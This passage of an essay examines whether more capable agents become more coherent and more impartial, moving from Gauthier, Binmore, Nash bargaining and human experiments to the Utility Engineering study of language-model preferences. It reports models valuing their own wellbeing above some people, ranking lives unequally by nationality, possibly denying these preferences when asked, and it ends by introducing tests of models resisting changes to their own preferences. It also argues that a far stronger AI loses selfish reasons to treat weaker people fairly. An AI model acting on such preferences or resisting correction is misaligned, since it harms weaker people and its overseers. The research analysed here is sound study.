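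Gauthier allows that agents often misjudge each other. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 90% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.35 points and straightforward ones 1.2. If the deception works 40% of the time, the averages are 1.25 and 1.4, so straightforward maximisers do better.

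Critics object that the benefit comes from being recognised as a cooperator, so an agent that could fake the disposition to cooperate would do better still. Greater capability could strengthen or weaken this objection, because it helps agents both to deceive and to detect deception. Gauthier accepts that an arrangement based on mutual benefit excludes animals and people with very severe disabilities, because others gain nothing by making agreements with them.

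### Binmore on choosing between equilibria

Repeated dealings can have many equilibria, so people need some way to settle on one. In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they let a group do this without fighting. He treats social life as a repeated game with no outside enforcer, so any arrangement that lasts must be an equilibrium. People can apply fairness norms by imagining what they would accept if they didn't know which role they would have.

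On this account, fairness never requires anyone to act against their own interests for long, because once the group has settled on an arrangement, each member does best by sticking to it.

A capable agent benefits from learning Binmore's norms. Two agents who both know that the local custom is to share equally will get five dimes each, while two who don't may both claim six and get nothing. But an agent benefits just as much from learning a custom that gives the older person seven dimes and the younger one three. Binmore expects the standards by which people compare their gains to adapt to the balance of power, so that in the long run the fair arrangement is close to what hard bargaining would have produced.

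### What bargainers get

Each person in a negotiation has a fallback, which is what they get if there is no agreement. Nash proposed that hard bargaining produces the division that maximises the product of their gains over these fallbacks. This division is called the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units to divide, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. If Ann gets x, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), which is highest when x is 5, so each gets 5.

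If Ann can get 4 units elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), which is highest when x is 7. Ann then gets 7 and Bob gets 3, so each gains 3 compared with no agreement. The product is 9, compared with 5 for an equal split. In general, each person gets their fallback plus half of what remains.

Nash's solution treats like cases alike. If Bob had the fallback of 4 instead of Ann, he would get the 7. The solution therefore satisfies the plainest form of universalizability, and it doesn't depend on who the parties are. But it doesn't give equal weight to equal interests. Ann gets more because her fallback is better, even if Bob needs the units just as much.

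Greater need can even reduce a person's share. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 again, but Bob is poor, so the first few units matter far more to him than later ones. If Bob's utility is the square root of his units and Ann's is the number of hers, the solution gives Ann about 6.7 units and Bob about 3.3. Bob gets less because he is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

The solution also gives people a reason to damage each other's fallbacks. If Ann's fallback is worth 4 and Bob's is worth 2, she gets 6. If she destroys Bob's fallback before they bargain, without losing anything herself, she gets 7. An agent trained to bargain for its own score would have the same incentive.

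### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Barry's *Theories of Justice* distinguishes two views of justice. The first, which Gauthier holds, is that justice consists of limits on self-interest that benefit everyone who accepts them. The second, which Barry defends, connects justice with impartiality.

Barry discusses a case invented by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, live in adjoining rooms with thin walls. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, but Matthew would rather both played. Luke therefore has more to lose than Matthew if the other threatens to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 that Luke gets. Both gain from the agreement, but it's hard to see why tolerating noise better should entitle Matthew to more evenings.

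Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, an essay on Barry's argument, says agreements like this rest on fear and vulnerability. The weaker party accepts because the alternatives are worse, so acceptance doesn't show that the terms are fair. The political theorist Albert Weale has tried to combine the mutual advantage and impartiality views, but *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues that they are incompatible and sides with Barry.

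The two views differ most over those who have nothing to bargain with. Hume held that the rules of justice exist because they keep society in order, which brings happiness and security, and that they lapse when they can no longer do this, as in a desperate famine. Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* quotes a passage in which Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He says we would owe them "gentle usage", but no justice in the strict sense. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, these creatures could obey us, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they take no part in the conventions that create rights and duties. Hume thought our relation to animals was plainly of this kind.

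Hume thinks humanity still requires us to be kind to such creatures. But this kindness comes from sympathy, and the creatures can't reward it or punish its absence. An AI system much stronger than the people around it would be in our position in Hume's example. If repeated dealings were its only reason for treating people fairly, that reason would weaken as people lost the power to reward, punish or leave it.

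### What might still protect the weak

Defenders of mutual advantage can point out that other people may learn how someone treats a weak partner. Suppose Ann deals with Cal, who always cooperates because he can't retaliate. If she exploits him once, she gains 1 point. But if her other partners find out and start defecting against her, she loses 1 point in every later round with each of them. With a 90% chance of another round each time, she can then expect to lose 9 points per partner. Even a 5% chance of discovery is enough to deter her if she has three such partners, because her expected loss is 1.35 points, which is more than the 1 point she gains.

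Tewolde and colleagues note that reputation works only if players can see enough of each other's past dealings and expect to play again. Ann's partners must also care how she treats Cal. They may decide that her cheating the powerless doesn't predict how she will treat them, and keep cooperating with her. Punishing Ann also hurts the punishers, since each partner who stops cooperating with her loses the benefits too. People who leave the punishing to others are called second-order free riders. The folk theorem applies here as well, since universal punishment of cruelty to the weak and no punishment at all can both be stable equilibria.

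Reputation also often promotes fairness only when the victim can refuse. In a model that Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund published in 2000, one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the second rejects it. Fair offers evolve if the players making them can find out what others have accepted before, because players who have turned down low offers get better ones. Cal can't refuse anything, so this kind of reputation wouldn't help him.

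A second reply is that an agent that is strong today may be weak tomorrow. Suppose whenever two agents meet, the stronger can exploit the weaker, which gives the stronger 3 and the weaker 0, or both can follow a norm that gives each 2. An agent that expects to be the stronger with probability p averages 3p without the norm and 2 with it, so it prefers the norm if p is below two thirds.

This argument works because exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma reduces the total payoff from 4 to 3. Splitting a cake unequally doesn't reduce the total. Skyrms points out that someone who has an even chance of either role, and cares only about the expected amount of cake, will find a split of 99% and 1% just as good as equal shares. Uncertainty about roles favours equality only for agents who mind the risk. An agent that may become weak might also prefer that everyone follow a norm, but it has a reason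 to follow the norm now only if doing so affects how stronger agents treat it later.

A third reply is that a general habit of fairness leaves an agent better off than deciding case by case. With a 90% chance of another round, Ann gets 20 points from a partner by cooperating throughout, and 30 by exploiting one who cannot retaliate. If one partner in twenty cannot retaliate, identifying and exploiting those partners gains her an average of half a point per partner. If she loses a full point each time she checks whether a partner can retaliate, she does better to treat everyone alike. This may be part of the reason people are polite to strangers they will never see again, although it would take studies of people to settle that. But if a more capable Ann loses only a tenth of a point per check, she does better to check and exploit the partners who cannot retaliate. Capability tends to make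 such checks easier, so this reason for fairness may weaken as agents improve.

Much the same is true of bargaining. If Ann's fallback rises from 4 to 8 while Bob's stays at 0, his share of the 10 units falls from 3 to 1. If she can get all 10 without him, he gets nothing.

A much stronger agent would still have a selfish reason to be fair if it needed something that weaker parties could withhold together. Suppose Ann depends on a hundred suppliers, any one of whom she could easily replace. She can drive a hard bargain with each, but if she cheats one and the other ninety-nine stop delivering, she loses her business. For this threat to work, the suppliers have to find out what she did, agree on what counts as cheating, and hold out longer than she can. Ann has an incentive to keep her dealings secret, to pay some suppliers well enough that they won't join the others, and to find a way to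 do without them all.

A developer could remove that incentive by training an agent to maximize the combined points of itself and everyone it deals with. The agent would then do better by giving Cal's points the same weight as its own, whether or not he could retaliate. But the equal weighting would come from the developer's choice of score, and a developer who scored only the agent's own points could train an equally skilled negotiator.

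## What studies of people show about intelligence, consistency and fairness

People differ in how well they reason, and researchers have measured how consistent people are and how fairly they behave. If premises 1 and 2 hold for capable reasoners in general, people who reason better should contradict themselves less often but be no more willing to give a stranger's interests equal weight.

### Consistency and wealth

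In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each online. In each choice, a person divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from choice to choice. People can reasonably divide the points differently, since a cautious person will spread them and a bolder one will favour the account with the better rate, but one person's choices can still contradict each other.

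Suppose Eva has a blue account and a red one, and always prefers more points to fewer. In one round she takes 20 blue and 40 red points when she could have had 40 blue and 30 red. In another she takes 40 blue and 20 red when she could have had 30 blue and 40 red. Her first choice implies that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red, because the option she turned down had just as many blue points and more red ones than 40 blue and 20 red. By the same reasoning, her second choice implies the opposite preference, so no utility function fits both choices.

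Choi and colleagues scored people by how much their budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Eva's budgets would have to shrink by 20%, so she scores 0.8. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. The average score was 0.881.

People with more education scored 2.6 percentage points higher on consistency than people with less. High earners outscored low earners by 3.3 points, and younger people outscored older people by 5.1. Education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and these gaps are small next to the 12 points by which the average person fell short of full consistency, but they are in the direction that premise 1 predicts.

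The researchers also compared the scores with household wealth. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with about 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. Controlling for income from earlier years as well hardly changed the result. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The finding is a correlation, and people with more money may get more practice at dividing it up. Still, it suggests that consistency is linked to success outside the laboratory, even though few of these people can have faced a money pump.

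A high score is little evidence that someone's aims are sensible. A person who put every point in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, even though blue points sometimes cost more than red ones and the two accounts were equally likely to pay. Twenty-nine participants nearly always put everything in one account. When the researchers also counted favoring the more expensive account as a mistake, the average score fell to 0.733. They write that their consistency test "makes no assumptions about what is reasonable to maximize". Likewise, someone dividing money between herself and a stranger could keep all of it every time and be perfectly consistent.

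### Intelligence in repeated games

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether intelligence affects cooperation, with a total of 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main sessions, students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play in groups with similar scores. The researchers didn't tell them how the groups were formed, and hardly anyone guessed.

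The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each repeated game. In each round, both players got 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, a player can expect 192 points from always cooperating and 125 from defecting from the start, because defecting gains 2 points in the first round but loses far more later.

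Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. The high-scoring group's rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low-scoring group's rate stayed at about 40%.

Proto and colleagues found little sign that the more intelligent students were nicer people. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one high-scoring session.

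They think this happened because the less intelligent students more often lost track of their own strategy. Psychologists call this goal neglect, which means failing to apply a rule that one knows and could state. After a round in which both players had cooperated, students in the low-scoring group were more likely to take the extra 2 points. Small differences like this add up over a game, which lasted four rounds on average. If each player slips in 2% of rounds, a pair has an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without a slip. If each slips in 10% of rounds, the chance is 43%.

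If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter only where breaking an arrangement brings an immediate gain. Proto and colleagues tested this with three other games. In the stag hunt, players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone. In the battle of the sexes, each player has a different favourite outcome and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate, so they do well by taking turns. The third game is the battle of the sexes with an added compromise that gives both players almost as much as their favourite outcome would.

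| Game | Effect of breaking the arrangement, this round | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | gains 2 points | high scorers cooperate much more |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | gains 4 points | high scorers compromise more |
| Stag hunt | loses 23 points | no significant difference |
| Battle of the sexes | loses 25 or 48 points | no significant difference |

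The pattern fits the explanation well, and it also fits the theory of repeated games, in which cooperating with a partner who can retaliate serves a player's own interests. The high scorers retaliated against defectors at least as often as the low scorers did. So the study gives good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperating benefits them, but almost no evidence that it makes them care more about their partners.

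Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. With the same information, more intelligent players in a battle of the sexes tried to force the outcome they preferred when the two outcomes were only slightly unequal, and coordination broke down. They gave way when the outcomes were more unequal.

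In two early sessions of the original study, Proto and colleagues told students their own scores and the session's average, and cooperation looked no different. That may be because the students didn't learn their particular partner's score. Distrusting a weaker partner is also different from exploiting one, since a player who expects her partner to slip has a reason to defect first, whether or not she wants to treat him fairly. Trying to force her favourite outcome on a weaker partner is closer to what game theory predicts from a strong agent concerned only with its own score.

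### Giving without a future

People have no selfish reason to cooperate in an anonymous game played only once. If they are generous in such games by habit, and work out their own interests only when they stop to think, then better reasoning could make them more selfish. David Rand and two colleagues reported evidence for something like this in 2012. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the 2012 experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people.

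Each participant got $4, or a similar amount in local money, and decided how much to put into a common pool with three strangers. The experimenters doubled the pool and split it equally, so every 2 cents contributed gave each of the four people 1 cent, including the contributor. If all four contributed everything, they would each end up with $8. Half the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 10 seconds.

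In the original experiment, people who decided quickly gave 15 percentage points more of their money than people who waited, but that figure excluded everyone who broke the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues included everyone, the difference was −0.37 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points. When they excluded people who broke the time limit, as the original study had, the difference was about 10 points.

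The exclusions can produce a gap even if time pressure has no effect on giving. Suppose half of all people are quick deciders who give 70% of their money, and half are slow deciders who give 50%. Both conditions then average 60%. If the researchers drop the slow deciders from the hurried group because they missed the deadline, that group's average rises to 70%, while the other group's stays at 60%. In the replication, 66% of the hurried participants missed the deadline, and only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand had found a gap of 1.3 points in time-pressure studies with everyone included, and 4.3 points with only those who followed the timing instructions.

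A few extra seconds of thought therefore seem to have little effect on generosity. People gave a lot in both conditions, contributing an average of at least 44% of the money in every laboratory. Some participants had misunderstood the game. Among those who answered the comprehension questions correctly, most of whom understood that contributing cost them money, the average was still at least 37% in both conditions in every laboratory.

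Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Burks and others that used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. The players met only once, so purely selfish players would have sent nothing. Players with higher IQ scores sent more. As receivers, they returned more than others did when their partner had been generous, and less when their partner had been stingy. This is evidence against the idea that more intelligent people are more selfish. But they rewarded generosity and punished stinginess, while an impartial person would give a stingy partner's interests the same weight as a generous partner's.

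### Impartial beneficence

Games like these measure cooperation and generosity, which are only indirect signs of impartiality. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire in Kahane, Everett and colleagues' *OUS English Original* (2018), measures impartiality more directly. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher computes two averages.

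Five statements concern "impartial beneficence". One is that people should care equally about everybody on the planet and not favour those close to them. Another is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere. The other four statements concern "instrumental harm", such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. In the general public, people's average scores on the two sets are only weakly related. People with psychopathic traits tend to accept sacrificing one person to save several, so a willingness to do harm for the greater good doesn't indicate equal concern for everyone.

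Agreeing with the impartial beneficence statements also takes more than impartiality. According to one, people are morally required to give up a leg to save a stranger's life. A person might believe that all lives count equally but reject this statement because she thinks morality can't demand so much of anyone. *Measuring Impartial Beneficence* (Mihailov, 2021) argues that these statements don't distinctively measure utilitarian judgement, because the concern they express is also part of Kantian ethics. This matters less for measuring impartiality than for measuring utilitarianism, since Kantians can be impartial too.

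Few studies have directly tested whether more intelligent people score higher for impartial beneficence. Research on intelligence and moral judgement has more often used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) ran three such studies and found no relation between intelligence and a preference for saving the larger number. Their result concerns instrumental harm (harming some people to help others), so it can't establish whether more intelligent people are more impartial.

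Surveys of people's values are a little more relevant, but their results conflict. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports two independent studies in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed all the measured moral values less strongly. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes a weak positive link between intelligence and benevolence. In such surveys, benevolence usually means concern for family and friends, which can be as partial as Robbie's concern for Harriet.

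Benevolence was linked to crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and vocabulary that people build up over time, but not to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is roughly what we would expect if people pick up benevolent values from their culture along with everything else they learn. But one weak correlation is not strong evidence, and people who read and study more may differ in many other ways.

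These studies don't find a strong and consistent link between intelligence and moral concern. We might expect one if reasoning ability by itself made people impartial, so the findings give premise 2 modest support.

### Ethics professors

If skill at moral reasoning changes conduct, the effect should show in professional ethicists, who spend years reasoning about what people owe one another. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) brings together 18 measures of behavior. Most compare ethics professors with other philosophers, and some include professors from other departments.

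According to voting records from five American states, ethicists voted as often as their colleagues did. Among books off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though students may have taken many of them. The researchers also sent professors more than 3,000 emails that looked as if undergraduates had written them. Ethicists answered 62% and other philosophers 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At conferences, ethicists' audiences left behind about as many cups as other audiences did.

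Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference between ethicists and the comparison groups. Ethicists did worse on the missing-books measure, and two measures of charity gave different results depending on the comparison group. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

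Many of these norms are about good manners, so following them is only weak evidence of impartiality. Eating meat and giving to charity are more direct tests, because they concern animals and strangers who can do nothing in return. Ethicists held stricter views on both than their colleagues. 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. More ethicists reported eating none in a normal week (27%, against 20% and 14%), so their views may have had some effect.

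The results for charity are harder to interpret. Two thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income in the previous year, a much larger share than among other philosophers (42%) but about the same as among professors in other fields (63%). The researchers had also promised half the people they surveyed a $10 donation to charity if they replied. The promise made no difference among ethicists, 59% of whom replied either way, but it raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%.

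Overall, ethicists were no more or less likely than others to act on their stated views. Schwitzgebel (2011) notes in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that ethicists' conduct matched their attitudes most closely on voting and least closely on charity. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) say in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that the findings challenge the view that intellectual reasoning strongly influences moral behaviour.

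Someone who thinks studying ethics improves behavior could answer that nobody knows how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps people with a weak conscience are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to average. The comparison groups were also highly educated, and a chemistry professor may already behave in the ways that moral reflection encourages. Still, the studies illustrate the gap between stating a norm and following it. Asking ethicists whether eating meat is wrong would have been a misleading way to find out whether they eat less of it.

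### From people to machines

The findings on consistency probably apply to machines better than the other findings do. Eva's choices waste points whatever she wants them for, and the same choices would waste a machine's points too. But the link between consistency and wealth doesn't show that losing money makes people consistent. Training corrects a model after each scored attempt, while few people get such direct feedback on how they divide their savings.

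Correlations with intelligence are less informative about impartiality, because they compare people who have much the same social motives. Whatever their test score, nearly everyone has some sympathy for others and some dislike of cheats, as a result of evolution and upbringing. We therefore can't infer from these correlations how a capable reasoner without those motives would behave. People's generosity in one-shot games shows that capable reasoners can be unselfish, but not that one without those motives would be.

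The results count somewhat against Singer's escalator, the idea that reasoning leads people towards impartiality. Singer could reply that it works over generations, as groups argue in public, and that comparing individuals living at the same time would not detect this. Railton suggests that moral and other understanding have a common source. Comparing people with and without ordinary social motives would test this better than comparing people with high and low IQ scores.

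Even the study of repeated games depends on human motives. Proto and colleagues assume that players of every level of intelligence aim for a simple, efficient outcome that leaves both about equally well off. If so, intelligence helps them reach that outcome and stick to it. The assumption seems reasonable for students. When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, the two groups' earnings converged by the end, and the high scorers didn't appear to take advantage of the others.

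But repeated play can also sustain unequal arrangements, such as Ann's plan to exploit Bob in every third round. A machine whose only goal was to earn points for itself could use its intelligence to carry out such a plan without mistakes.

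## Whether language models' preferences and answers grow more coherent with capability

If Premise 1 is true, more capable language models will have more coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time. They released a preprint in February 2025, then changed one of the main measures and several of the figures for the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

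### From forced choices to a utility function

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, and others the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter or a position. If a model chooses a kayak over a coffee mug in 17 of the 20 answers, it prefers the kayak 85% of the time.

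The researchers used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They began with random pairs, then mostly added pairs of outcomes that the model seemed to value almost equally and that they had rarely asked about.

Next they fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value a chooser puts on an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the value varies. The values follow a bell curve, so the probability of choosing x over y is

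P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a kayak has an average value of 1, a mug 0 and a parking fine −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the language model will choose the kayak over the mug 84% of the time, the mug over the fine 84% of the time, and the kayak over the fine 98% of the time. A language model with a stable ranking will choose the kayak over the fine about that often. One with circular preferences will usually choose the fine over the kayak, and no set of averages can fit all three choices. A good fit is therefore a sign of coherent preferences.

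Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on random pairs that they had left out of the fitting. In the NeurIPS version, they report that the utilities predicted the usual choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The preprint instead used cross-entropy, a measure of misfit that heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the formula gives the kayak a 98% chance against the fine, the penalty is about 0.02 when the model always chooses the kayak and 3.8 when it always chooses the fine.

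### What changed with scale

The researchers compared their measures with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A correlation of 100% or −100% would mean the results lie exactly on a straight line.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score, NeurIPS version | First preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utilities | 75.6% (accuracy) | −76.7% (misfit) |
| Average confidence in choices | 87.3% | 80.0% |
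| Frequency of preference cycles | −78.7% | −78.7% |
| Error in valuing gambles with stated odds | −87.4% | −90.9% |
| Error in valuing gambles with unstated odds | −67.6% | −76.8% |
| Error in valuing means to an end | −55.6% | −66.0% |

The figures for fit have opposite signs because one version measures fit and the other measures misfit. In both versions, utilities more accurately describe the choices of more capable models.

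To look for cycles, the researchers drew three outcomes at random and estimated the probability that a model's preferences between them were circular. They report that this probability falls below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o seems to do slightly worse, at about 2.5%, if the logarithm they give for its probability (−1.61) is in base 10, as it is in their chart. The same conversion gives about 33% for random answers.

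The researchers also tested whether models value a gamble at its expected utility. Suppose a model's choices give $100 a utility of 0.4 and $0 a utility of −0.8. An even chance of each should then have a utility of −0.2. If the model's choices between this gamble and other outcomes imply a utility of 0.1 instead, the error is 0.3. More capable models made smaller errors, both when they were given the odds and when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is.

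The researchers wrote 20 scenarios to test whether models value means for the sake of ends. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves the company. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.4 and not working hard −0.6. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering Bob's chances of promotion, the errors were much larger and no longer shrank with scale. This result is related to means-end coherence, but a model could value hard work for the sake of promotion and still omit a necessary step in a task.

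These trends are in the direction premise 1 predicts, but they don't show that training on tasks caused them. The 23 models differ in size, amount of training text and later training. Larger models also understand the questions better, and a small model that often misreads them will produce cycles in its answers even if its preferences aren't circular.

The models' preferences may also be coherent because they learned from human writing, which mostly expresses coherent preferences. People nearly always treat $500,000 as better than $10, and an asteroid impact as worse than either. The researchers found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. If so, coherence may itself be partly a norm learned from text, which would weaken the contrast between premises 1 and 3. To separate these causes, researchers could compare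 one model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks.

### Ties and the order of the options

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They infer that GPT-4o always answers "A" when it is indifferent, because the question has no option for indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Across many models, the utilities fitted the models' choices better when the researchers averaged the two orders, which counts these answers as ties.

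That is good evidence that the answers have some structure. But the model may have a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album in Thornley's example, instead of being exactly indifferent. To find out, researchers could offer GPT-4o $3,100 or the car. If it was exactly indifferent before, it should now choose the money in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, it probably has a gap. The utility model can't represent a gap, so it gives the two options roughly equal values in either case. The study is therefore better evidence that preferences become transitive than that they become complete.

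Averaging also removes order effects, which could matter in use. A seller could easily steer a shopping assistant that takes whichever option comes first when it has no strong preference. The researchers report that order effects become rarer in larger models, and the rise in average confidence reflects this.

They also checked whether other superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed them after long software-engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these versions, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on one particular wording, though every version still forced a choice between two options.

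### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which language models chose rationally in small tasks, such as a handful of budget allocations. Those tasks resemble the test that Choi and colleagues gave Dutch adults. Mazeika and colleagues' own experiment on choices over time is less favourable to premise 1.

The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. By varying the later sum, they estimated the amount at each delay that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. They then compared exponential discounting, in which each extra month reduces the value of a reward by the same percentage, with hyperbolic discounting, in which the first few months reduce it by a larger percentage than later ones do.

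The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −57.6%), while the exponential curve's error hardly changed. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind merely because time has passed. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only about $982 to it now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because these are worth about $470 and $455 to it now. After 12 months, it will prefer the $1,000. A trader could charge the agent a small fee to reserve the later payment and another to switch to the earlier one when the year is up. An agent that discounts exponentially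 at a fixed rate doesn't reverse its choice in this way.

The researchers always offered a choice between an immediate payment and a later one, so they didn't observe any model reversing its choice. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Still, the result suggests that models can become more like people as they become more capable, even where human habits are less coherent than the textbook alternative.

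### Unequal exchange rates

The same method can estimate how much a model values one person compared with another. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, and about different amounts of wellbeing for different people and AI systems. For each group X, they fitted a curve to the utility of N lives,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

and calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. Suppose a is 1 for both groups, while b is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. One life in the first group then has the same utility as about 2.7 lives in the second.

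GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives. Among lives in the 11 countries compared, those in Nigeria and Pakistan ranked highest, those in China were in the middle and those in the United States ranked last. In a comparison of religions, one atheist life was worth roughly 10 Christian lives. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents ranked above that of some well-known people. The researchers note that asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

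Like Robert, the hospital administrator with different rates for young and old, a model can be coherent while its stable ranking depends on nationality. But the published country rates describe only one model, so they don't show whether more capable models treat nationalities more or less equally, as a test of premise 2 would need to.

The rates also depend on how strongly a model responds to numbers. If a is 0.2 for both groups in the example above, the same difference in b gives a rate of about 148 to 1. A model that gives slightly more weight to one country than another, and hardly any to how many people are saved, will therefore seem to value lives very unequally. The preprint's chart for individuals included a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, which probably results more from extending a nearly flat curve than from how much the model values anyone.

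In an online discussion of the preprint, critics objected to a more basic step. The prompt describes the two options as observations about the state of the world, so a model may compare them as pieces of news. News that 100 patients in a poor country have survived a terminal illness might be more surprising than the same news from a rich country, and it might suggest that medicine in the poor country has improved. A model that preferred the news from the poor country could still value the patients' lives equally.

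The research team replied that it had intended models to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, relative to an assumed baseline. The critics answered that the result is then not the value of a life in the ordinary sense. One proposed specifying in each option who lives and who dies, so that a model must either save 600 Christians and let 500 Muslims die, or save the 500 Muslims and let the 600 Christians die. The team also argued that its wording for this experiment already implied such a choice, but one critic thought this contradicted its first reply.

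In the NeurIPS version, the researchers acknowledge part of the problem, which is that models may assume different baselines. A model that believes scientists have already cured cancer would place little value on news of a cure. The news objection casts much more doubt on the exchange rates than on the findings about cycles, because a model that ranked pieces of news consistently would still have coherent preferences.

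Other researchers have found that adding a neutral option to a rating scale can greatly change a model's apparent cultural preferences. The Utility Engineering team also said in the discussion that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, although the NeurIPS version doesn't include this result. If the result holds up, the unequal rates describe a model's quick answers better than its considered ones.

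In the post *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the exchange-rate calculations on newer models with a similar method. Arctotherium found that only one model in the post, Grok 4 Fast from Elon Musk's xAI, was roughly equal in its treatment of race and sex. This suggests that unequal rates aren't unique to GPT-4o. But the exercise is informal and relies on the same assumptions as the original about what the answers mean, so it doesn't resolve the critics' objections.

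### Resistance to changed preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate futures in which their own preferences have changed. In each future, the model's preference between two outcomes from the main experiment had reversed. The reversals ranged from mild, such as coming to prefer a mug to a kayak, to severe, such as coming to prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak. The researchers measured severity by the difference between the two outcomes' utilities.

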